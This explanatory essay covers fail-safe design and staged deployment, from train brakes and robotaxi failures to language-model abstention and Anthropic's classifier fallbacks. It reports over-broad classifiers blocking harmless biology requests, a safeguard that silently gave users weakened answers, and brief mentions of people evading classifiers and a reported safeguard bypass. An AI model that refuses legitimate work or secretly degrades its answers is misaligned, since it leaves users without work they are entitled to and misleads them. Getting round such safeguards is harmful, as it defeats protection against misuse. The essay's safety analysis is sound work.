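# Fail-safe design, prototypes and staged deployment as ways to limit harm from AI systems

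## What are the three strategies, and where do they come from?

Fail-safe design, prototyping and staged deployment are three ways to limit the harm a technology does when something in it goes wrong. They come from older engineering and medicine, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use versions of each. Smartphone makers use all three. If a phone overheats, it shuts itself down, so the owner cannot use it for a while but does not get burned. Before the phone went on sale, its maker built early versions and dropped, soaked and overcharged them. When the maker releases new software, it commonly sends it to a small share of phones first, watches for crashes, and stops the rollout if there are too many.

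A fail-safe system is designed so that a fault, or the loss of a part, leaves it in a condition that does no harm. Engineers call this condition the safe state. Examples are a stopped train, a switched-off phone and, for an AI system, a refused request. A fail-safe system may well be unreliable, because the definition covers only what happens after a fault, not how often faults occur.

A prototype is an early or partial version that a developer builds to answer a question about the design, not to serve users at large. When it fails, the developer loses some time, but nobody else is affected if the test is well isolated.

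Staged deployment expands a system's use in steps. Between steps, the deployer decides whether to continue, wait, or return users to the previous version, which software engineers call a rollback. OpenAI's staged release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 is an early AI example. Staged deployment is also called staggered deployment, phased deployment, or gradual rollout.

### Safe design as engineers practise it

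The earliest use of the term "safety factor" in the Oxford English Dictionary dates from 1858, in a manual of applied mechanics, but a general theory of safe design came much later. Boilers, bridges and reactors each had their own rules. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Hansson (2006) knew of no fully general account, so he described four practices that many branches of engineering share.

Engineers first remove the hazard where they can. For example, they would rather replace a flammable material with a fireproof one than keep it and control its temperature. They also build in spare strength. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 should bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. They add what Hansson calls negative feedback, a mechanism that shuts the system down when a device fails or its operator loses control. His examples are the valve that lets steam out of a boiler and the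 dead man's handle that stops a train when the driver falls asleep. Finally, they set up several barriers in a chain and try to make each independent of the one before, so that the second still works if the first fails.

Two years later, *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. The first two correspond to removing hazards and adding spare strength in the 2006 article. Safe fail includes the steam valve and the dead man's handle. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the machine, such as audits, training and posted warnings.

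Safety strategies can be grouped in other ways, and the choice of grouping matters little. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) divides them into inherent, passive, active and procedural strategies, and credits this division to a 1996 publication. Fields also use the terms differently. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* (van Gelder, Klaassen and colleagues, 2021) compared eight engineering disciplines and found "fail-safe design" applied to aircraft that remain controllable after the automatic flight control fails, to kill switches in engineered organisms, and to tools that check a program's properties before it runs. The aircraft and the kill switches fit the definition above, but the checking tools serve a different purpose because they prevent faults.

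Hansson also asked what a system should be safe against, which is an important question for AI. People hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses, but usually not if somebody climbs the arches or throws things at the boats below, even though a designer can sometimes prevent such acts far more easily than anyone can later. AI developers have to deal with both broken parts and people who want the system to cause harm, and a fail-safe that works against the first may do nothing against the second.

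### Protection against what nobody has calculated

Both works use a distinction from decision theory to explain why an engineer would add a second barrier when calculations show that one is enough. In a decision under risk, the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as at a roulette table. In a decision under uncertainty, they are unknown or known too imprecisely to use, and sometimes the list of possible outcomes is itself incomplete. Hansson thinks that almost every real decision is made under uncertainty. Engineers who treat a problem as one of known probabilities are simplifying, often sensibly. But some things can't be treated this way at all, such as human behaviour. In Hansson's example, drivers who got better brakes drove faster or braked later.

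Safety factors show how a single measure can cover both. According to standard accounts of structural mechanics, they compensate for five sources of failure:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw
- material worse than the designer foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- a way of failing that nobody knows about
- human error, for instance in the design

Loads and materials vary, and engineers can often describe the variation with a probability distribution, but they have little data on the extremes. Two curves may fit the measured strengths of a steel equally well in the middle and disagree widely about how often a very weak piece turns up, which is what the engineer needs to know. The last three items are errors in the theory or in its use, and a calculation cannot include a reliable correction for the chance that the calculation is wrong. Spare strength still gives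 the bridge with a factor of 2 some protection against a mistake that its designers never identified.

Hansson's argument for multiple barriers starts from the Titanic. The ship had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People therefore thought it was unsinkable, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. If a shipbuilder now presented a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and calculated that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, Hansson would still keep the lifeboats, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster.

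This seems right about lifeboats, but the same reasoning supports a third barrier behind the second and a fourth behind that. The article offers no rule for when there are enough barriers, and Hansson leaves that to the engineer's judgment. He also relies on reasoning and well-chosen cases, and did not compare accident rates in designs with and without the practices. His argument does establish that a low estimate of the probability of failure is a poor reason for leaving out measures that would limit its effects. Möller (2009), in *Thick Concepts in Practice*, built this point into the concept of safety, which on his account includes how unsure people are of their own knowledge.

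### The move to machine learning

Applying these groups to AI goes back to two papers. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, knew of no earlier work that analysed machine learning with a precise, decision-theoretic definition of safety. He took a definition from the engineering literature, in which safety means reducing both risk and uncertainty about events severe enough to count as harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, extended the argument to surgical robots, self-driving cars and loan decisions.

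Their starting point is what training normally does. A machine-learning system adjusts a model $h$ to make its average error on a set of examples as small as possible:

$$R^{emp}_m(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ the right answer, $L$ the penalty for the difference between the model's answer and the right one, and $m$ the number of examples. This limits risk, meaning the expected penalty, as long as the examples resemble the cases the system will meet. It does little about uncertainty. The examples may come from a different population, and some kinds of cases may have no examples. In an IBM project to predict which employees would resign, the data included one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody similar. A good average over many cases also gives little assurance when a model will make only a handful of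 predictions, each about a patient.

So the two papers looked for a counterpart to each engineering group. For inherently safe design they proposed models that people can read, and the exclusion of inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome. For safety reserves they proposed training against the worst case. If $\theta$ stands for an unknown circumstance, such as the share of sick people among future patients, the designer looks for the model that makes

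$$\max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)}$$

as small as possible, where $R(h,\theta)$ is the model's expected cost in circumstance $\theta$ and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest cost anyone could have achieved knowing $\theta$ in advance. For safe fail they proposed the reject option, in which the model gives no prediction and a person decides. Their procedural safeguards were software that warns inexperienced operators of mistakes, and open code and data that outsiders can audit.

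Some of these examples fit the strategy better than others. Removing the hydrogen from an airship removes the danger of the hydrogen burning, but a readable model can still contain a bad rule that somebody has to notice. In the IBM project, the readable rules showed that a few of the predictive features came from contracts that bound staff to stay for a fixed time after IBM bought their company, a pattern that would not last. This is a good illustration of how one fault was caught, but a person still had to find it before the hazard could be removed.

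The worst-case formula has a different weakness, because it protects only against the values of $\theta$ that the designer thought to include. A thick beam gives some protection against causes that nobody listed, which was the main reason for having the reserve.

Varshney reserved safety strategies for consequential uses, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing. Low-stakes services at large scale, such as choosing the top story on a web portal, could rely on billions of data points and on large experiments with live users. A chatbot that answers medical questions for millions of people is both consequential and large-scale. Readable models are not much help with it, since language models are deep neural networks, which Varshney gave as an example of models too complex for people to foresee how they will react to new conditions. Developers can still design out some hazards, for instance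 by not connecting a model to a bank account, but they have to rely more on the other groups of strategies.

Both papers describe their lists of strategies as "far from fully developed", and neither measured whether systems built on them cause fewer accidents. Of the three strategies, only fail-safe design has its own category. Varshney and Alemzadeh classify simulating rare failures in a virtual environment, which is close to prototyping, as a procedural safeguard. Staged deployment does not appear in either paper.

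### Why testing cannot finish the job

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, but developers of a learned system supply examples and a measure of success, and training produces the rule, which may consist of billions of numbers. Developers use training largely because they cannot write the rule themselves. No one has a complete description of a helpful and harmless answer to every possible request, so developers have no standard against which to check every answer. Varshney and Alemzadeh made the same observation about robots and cars, which have so many possible outcomes that it is nearly impossible to list them, let alone judge how bad each would be.

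The number of possible inputs is just as big a problem. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{80}$ twenty-word messages, roughly the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Engineers don't have to test a bridge under every load, because a bridge that holds forty tonnes will also hold thirty. Learned systems have no such guarantee, and a model that handles one wording of a request correctly may mishandle the next.

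Testing a sample helps, up to a point. If a tester draws 10,000 requests at random from real use and finds no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles ten million requests a day could still have up to about 3,000 failures daily. The estimate also holds only while people keep using the system as they did when the tester drew the sample.

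Some faults will therefore reach users, however careful the developer is. Van Gelder and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about engineering in general: because people can't anticipate everything, some "learning by doing" is unavoidable. They also describe a difficulty with this, the Collingridge dilemma. As a technology develops, people learn more about its risks but become less able to control it. Staged deployment is an attempt to learn about the risks while a release is still easy to roll back.

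### How the strategies divide the work

A rough formula shows why people propose the three together. The harm to expect from a fault is about

$$\text{harm} \approx p \times n \times s$$

where $p$ is the chance that the fault strikes a given user, $n$ the number of users exposed and $s$ the damage to each one it strikes. Work on prototypes lowers $p$, because the developer finds faults and removes them before anyone is exposed. Stages keep $n$ small while a remaining fault is still undiscovered. Fail-safes lower $s$.

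In a hypothetical case, a fault affects one in 1,000 users of a service with ten million users. If everyone gets the system at once, the fault affects 10,000 people. If one per cent of users get it first and the developer notices the fault and rolls the system back, it affects 100. If a fail-safe also turns nine in ten of those 100 failures into harmless refusals, ten people are harmed.

The multiplication somewhat overstates how much the strategies reduce harm. Staged deployment helps only if a fault appears while the stage is small, and a slow or rare fault may not. The multiplication also assumes that the people harmed are the users, but a model that helps one person write malicious software can harm people far outside the first one per cent of users. Fail-safes don't prevent all harm either. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that interrupted operations and minor injuries are still reported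 with surgical robots despite their safe-fail mechanisms, often because an instrument malfunction coincides with the surgeon's actions and the patient's history.

Hansson's condition for his chain of barriers was that each should be independent of the others. A developer who misjudges what people will ask of a system may well test the prototype on the wrong requests, watch for the wrong signs in the first stage and set the fail-safe to trigger on the wrong things. That one mistake would then weaken all three strategies, and the product in the formula would be much too low.

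## What does it take for a machine to fail safely?

Train brakes show how a fail-safe works. In George Westinghouse's first air brake, of 1869, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to press the brakes on, so a train with a broken pipe had no brakes. In the 1870s Westinghouse reversed the arrangement so that a loss of pressure in the pipe applied the brakes, and trains still use this principle.

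A compressor on the locomotive keeps a pipe along the whole train full of air. Each carriage has its own tank of compressed air and a valve that connects the pipe, the tank and the brake. While the pressure in the pipe is high, the valve fills the tank and leaves the brake off. To slow down, the driver lets some air out of the pipe. The pipe pressure then drops below the tank pressure, the difference pushes the valve across, and air from the tank presses the brake blocks against the wheels. If the train breaks in two, the hoses between the carriages tear apart and the pipe empties. The valves in both halves move just as they do when the driver brakes, and both halves stop.

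This design meets three conditions. The train has a safe state, which is standing still. The fault itself stops the train, because the escaping air applies the brakes. Nobody has to detect the fault. Every ordinary stop also tests the mechanism.

Even on a railway, stopping is not always safe. A standing train is safe only because signals hold back the next one, and driving a burning train out of a tunnel is usually safer than stopping inside. Brakes held on by air pressure can also release if the air leaks. In July 2013, firefighters shut down the only running locomotive of an oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec because it had caught fire. The air holding the locomotives' brakes on then slowly leaked away, the hand brakes could not hold the train, and it rolled into the town and killed 47 people.

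### Passive and active safeguards

The air brake is a passive safeguard, meaning that it protects without needing to detect anything. The safety engineer Leveson (2006) lists others in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*. If a bathyscaphe (a deep-diving vessel) loses power, the magnets holding its ballast release it and the vessel rises. If the cable to a railway semaphore breaks, the arm moves to "stop". These devices are dependable because they rely on physics, but they restrict the designer's choices, and for many hazards nobody has found one.

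The alternative is an active safeguard, which has to detect the danger and then act. *Technical Requirements for Safety-Related Systems* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, describes the usual layout. A sensor detects an unsafe condition, such as a motor running too fast, and a controller then triggers a switch or valve that puts the machine into its safe state. Any of these parts can fail, so engineers rate the whole chain by the probability that it will not work when needed. The draft international standard that the article explains has four levels, with a failure probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at the lowest level and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 at the highest.

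Leveson says an active safeguard must also detect danger early enough for the machine to reach its safe state before an accident. Where a passive design is impossible, she wants extremely reliable detectors. Some plants therefore add equipment that regularly simulates the danger to test the sensor, and a monitor to check that the tests take place. Leveson points out that each addition makes the protection more complex and so less likely to work.

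False alarms are the other drawback. Suppose a plant has two independent detection channels, each of which misses a real danger with probability $q$ and raises false alarms at rate $r$. If either channel can shut the plant down, a danger gets through only when both miss it, with probability $q^2$, but false shutdowns come at about $2r$. If both channels must agree, false shutdowns almost disappear, but the chance of a miss rises to about $2q$. The draft standard compares designs that reach the same safety level. One that lets either channel shut the plant down has a false shutdown about every 0.8 years and needs a full equipment test every three years. One that requires both to agree has a false shutdown about every 1,281 years but needs a full test every three months. Repeated false shutdowns tempt staff to switch the protection off, so Leveson advises designers to make restarting quick.

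The $q^2$ also holds only if the channels fail independently. Two copies of the same program share its mistakes. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, having a second team write a different program helps less than one might expect, because most mistakes are in the specification both teams work from.

### Machines that cannot stop

An aeroplane can't simply stop in mid-flight, so its designers have to make it fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault for at least long enough to land. They duplicate critical parts, isolate them from each other and make sure the pilots learn of a failure, since they may then need to fly the plane differently. A disagreement between two flight computers reveals a fault but not which computer has it, whereas with three, the two that agree can outvote the third.

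The backup can be simpler than the main system. Some aircraft are too unstable for a pilot to fly without computer help, and Leveson notes that these carry analogue backups with fewer functions. Designers also choose which part will break first. If an engine loses several fan blades and starts to shake violently, its mounting is meant to give way before the wing does, so that the engine falls off.

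For smaller components, the choice is often between failing open and failing closed. When the power fails, a furnace's fuel valve should close and a cooling-water valve should open. A fire exit should unlock, and a bank vault should stay locked. In each case the designer can fit a spring that moves the part to the safer position when it loses power. But sometimes both positions are dangerous. If the locks on prison cells fail open, the prisoners can leave, and if they fail closed during a fire, the prisoners may die. A fixed default isn't enough here, so somebody has to judge the situation at the time.

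### What a driverless car can fall back to

A driverless car is more like the prison than the furnace. Unlike an aeroplane, it can stop, but no signalling system then keeps other traffic away from it. It also depends on active safeguards whose detectors are weak. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that conventional software monitors look for things like hardware errors and crashed programs. A neural network can overlook a pedestrian without any such fault, and it may report its wrong answer with high confidence. There are methods for estimating its uncertainty, but one described in the paper needed 128 runs of the network per estimate, which is slow for a moving car.

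The industry calls the car's safe state the "minimal risk condition". The term comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3, a person in the car must take over when the system signals them to. At level 4, the system must reach the minimal risk condition without human help.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that a "minimal risk condition" is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk does not have to be the lowest available, and J3016 disclaims any role as a safety standard. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for years that a stop should have to meet some minimum level of safety to count. He also questions what "level 4" means for a car that waits for a remote employee's advice. The label fits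 if the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition in the meantime. If it just pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably more accurate.

Failing safely is difficult in practice because a car can stop in several ways. Braking on the spot is quick and requires little knowledge of the surroundings, but it leaves the car blocking the road. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to move again, and something may be in the way.

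### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate what happened next, and Koopman built a timeline from their reports.

Both cars set off when the light changed. A woman walked into the crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph. The Cruise car's left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, with her underneath.

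The car was then in a stable, stopped condition, but it moved off again a twentieth of a second later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why. After a collision, the software made the car either pull over or stay put, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact and made the car start to pull over. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise added in its summary of the investigation that the car was already in the outermost lane, and that a mapping error contributed to the manoeuvre.

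The car had better information than its software used. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds and could see and hear that the car had hit someone, but by then it was already pulling over. A much cruder check ended the manoeuvre. The trapped woman's body resisted the car's motion, the front wheel spun, and the software treated the wheel slip as a fault in the car and slowed it to a stop. Without that check, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

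Exponent found no broken hardware or malfunctioning software. The fail-safe did what its designers intended for a side impact, but the situation called for the opposite response. A safeguard like an air brake, which responds to a failed part, would not have been triggered.

People disagree about how much of this Cruise could have prevented. The company wrote that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Koopman, using Exponent's figures, replies that braking when she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, would have avoided contact. He also thinks the car should not have moved again without approval from the remote staff. Keeping a car in a traffic lane after every minor bump makes a second collision more likely. But this car had just lost track of a pedestrian directly in front of it, and waiting a few seconds on a city street at night seems a small risk by comparison.

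Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless cars and said that with the update the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each car drove 40,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 38 million miles, so this could happen from nearly four times a year to once every two and a half years. California had by then suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging.

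### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had a different problem two years later. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and found that they worked during smaller power cuts.

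This time the requests came from hundreds of cars at once. Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. At about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and answers slowed. The company suspended its service at 5:55 pm. In those eleven hours its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest. The number of stops is an imperfect measure of the failure because it includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had at first refused to give this number, citing trade secrets.

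A rough calculation shows how a cautious rule can produce a traffic jam. Let $N$ cars share $S$ remote staff. Each answer takes $m$ minutes, and each car drives for $d$ minutes between requests. Once the staff are fully occupied, the average wait for an answer is about

$$w = \frac{Nm}{S} - m - d$$

Waymo told a city hearing that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. If all 70 served 800 cars in San Francisco and each answer took one minute, about one request per car per hour would keep some 13 staff busy, and no car would wait. If each car requested help after every five minutes of driving, it would wait 5.4 minutes for a free employee, and about 450 of the 800 cars would be stationary at any moment. These request rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. There is almost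 no delay below a certain load, so a rule that makes cars stop and request help can look harmless in a small fleet for years. Adding cars without adding staff brings the fleet closer to that load.

Other drivers can usually get round one stopped robotaxi, but hundreds can block the streets that emergency crews need. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also written on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation. The city's records probably omit many cases because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

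Waymo's emergency hotline, the second backup, was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The power cut had also reached some of Waymo's own facilities, so the company had begun calling cars back to depots at about 3 pm. Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm. Waymo had already suspended its service by then, but getting the cars out of the way took hours.

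Accounts of the cause differ somewhat. CBS News reported that mobile phone service failed and the cars lost contact with Waymo. It also quoted Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, who said the cars could have pulled over without a connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. Waymo's filing describes slow answers rather than lost contact, which fits better with the fact that the large majority of cars eventually drove on. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Smith raised the possibility that the company handled the queue of requests badly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car separately.

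Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that the cars there no longer need to ask before crossing, a company manager said at the hearing covered in Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should help in the next power cut, but it removes a human check from some crossings and does little for an emergency that confuses the cars in some other way. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations.

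Stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). In November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). San Francisco's agencies want the state to require emergency plans from every operator, test those plans in joint exercises, and tighten the requirements as a fleet grows.

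## What can a language model or an AI agent fall back to?

When a language model gives a wrong answer, usually no part has broken, and the text reads as fluently as a right answer. A drop in air pressure triggers a train's air brakes, but a wrong answer produces no comparable signal, so developers have to choose both a safe state and a trigger for it. The system can decline to answer, pass the case to a person or a weaker model, undo what it has done, or stop. Undoing and stopping matter most for AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running programs or sending messages.

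### Declining to answer

Varshney's reject option follows a rule that Chow (1970) worked out for pattern-recognition machines in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_a$ the cost of abstaining. A right answer costs nothing. Answering then costs $(1-p)C_e$ on average, and abstaining always costs $C_a$, so the system should answer only if

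$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_a, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > 1-\frac{C_a}{C_e}$$

If an error does 100 units of harm and abstaining does 5, the system should answer only when it is more than 95% confident. If an error does only 10 units of harm, the threshold falls to 50%. The right threshold therefore depends on the use, and a general chatbot often cannot determine whether a question about a drug dose comes from a student or from a parent with a sick child.

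The rule also needs a trustworthy value of $p$. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and likewise at every other level. If a model reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time, each such answer has an average loss of 20, four times the loss from abstaining. Calibration alone isn't enough. A model that is right on 70% of questions and reports 70% confidence for each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

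In 2025 tests, language models were rather poor at recognizing when they could not answer a question. Phan and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence in their answers to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard expert questions. The models got most of them wrong while reporting high confidence, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. This overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the exam includes only questions that leading models had failed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions with no good answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing. Larger models did little better than small ones, and training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

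*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucination partly to how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. In Chow's terms, this sets $C_a$ equal to $C_e$, which makes the threshold zero, so a model should always guess. OpenAI showed the effect by comparing two of its models on short factual questions. The older one abstained on 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model has the higher accuracy, but if an error costs 100 and an abstention costs 5, its total cost per 100 questions is 7,505, against 2,860 for the newer one. Even the newer model was wrong in more than half of the answers it gave, far short of what a 95% threshold requires. Later models may well do better.

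### Passing the case to a person

The cost of abstaining depends on what happens to the question afterwards. If a reviewer takes over, it is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. If a review costs 2, a mistake costs 100 and the reviewer errs in 3% of cases, then $C_a = 2 + 0.03 \times 100 = 5$, which is one way to arrive at the figure above.

Human review becomes harder to provide as the number of cases grows, as the queue for Waymo's remote staff showed. A chatbot with millions of users would need an enormous staff to review even 1% of conversations. Developers can keep human review for the few cases where an error would do serious harm, but the rest need a fallback that can handle the volume.

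### Passing the request to a weaker model

A correct answer can also do harm, for instance by helping someone write malicious software, and the model's confidence in the answer doesn't measure that risk. Developers therefore run a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks or diverts those it flags as dangerous.

Harmful requests are rare, which makes most of a classifier's alarms false. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of these but also flags 0.5% of harmless requests. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, of which it flags 95. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are true is

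$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.005} \approx 1.9\%$$

If the developer refuses every flagged request, it turns away about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. Even with a tenth as many false alarms, about five in six flagged requests would be harmless.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them makes each false alarm less of a problem for the user. As an invented example, suppose a refusal is ten times as bad for a harmless user as a weaker model's answer. The developer could then flag 5% of harmless requests instead of 0.5% without making harmless users worse off overall. If the wider classifier caught 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, one in 100 would reach the stronger model instead of five. This works only if the weaker model can't give the dangerous help itself.

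In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a less capable model as the fallback for Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but with extra safeguards. According to the system card (a safety report published with the model), new classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building frontier AI. When a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, the request goes to a model from the Opus line.

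Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the arrangement as of autumn 2026. Biology requests go to Opus 5, and offensive cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned switching off, a block pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

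Programs that use the model through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal by default. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers to request the fallback in every call. If Opus is too overloaded to take over, the interface fails closed, like the furnace's fuel valve, and returns a refusal. If several agents work on one task, only the agent that received the refusal moves to Opus.

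Test scores indicate how much the fallback helps. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from the testing firm Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback on and 55.56% when Vals counted refusals as failures. So for more than a third of these harmless questions, Opus gave the right answer after the classifiers stopped Fable. Over Vals' whole index, the difference was 0.22 points. The false alarms therefore mostly affect people in a few fields, and Anthropic's help page says that Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 are unsuitable for professional biology research.

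Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to block almost all biology requests at launch because the alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. Anthropic said at the time that more than 95% of all Fable 5 sessions had no fallback. Its classifiers include a safety margin, which means they also block some requests that are very likely harmless. In August the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules in more detail and retrained it, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

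Later models use the same design:

- Opus 5.5, from September 2026, sends certain cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and some biology requests to Opus 5, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that it has a temporarily wider margin against attempts to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards, while the company works on false alarms.
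- Fable 5.2, from November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the reductions as about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology.

These are relative figures from the developer's own tests, and they don't include the share of requests that the classifiers block or the share of blocks that are mistaken. Blocks can fall because the classifier is better or because its threshold is looser, and the percentages alone don't show which happened. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's.

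Opus 5.5 also shows that a fallback can become unsuitable as models improve. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) rates it equal to Fable 5.1 on most work, so it now needs weaker models to fall back to. Much of the protection here depends on the classifiers. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

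One of Fable 5's original safeguards fell back to a deliberately weakened answer on some requests about building frontier AI, without telling the user, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it made the safeguard visible. In an apology quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, the company acknowledged that a visible safeguard is easier to work around, so it has to be broader and will raise more false alarms. Visibility still seems worth these drawbacks, because a user who doesn't know that an answer is weak may rely on it.

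The 95% detection rate in the example also depends on people not adapting their harmful requests to avoid detection. If each request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who sends 20 has a 64% chance that at least one does. Anthropic's newer safeguards therefore also check for patterns across many requests. After a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards led to US export controls, the company added a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure applies to a technique the company already knew about, and the rate for new techniques may differ.

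### Limiting and undoing what an agent does

An agent may take hundreds of steps on a task. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 steps is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%. Developers therefore also need to limit the damage a mistake can do.

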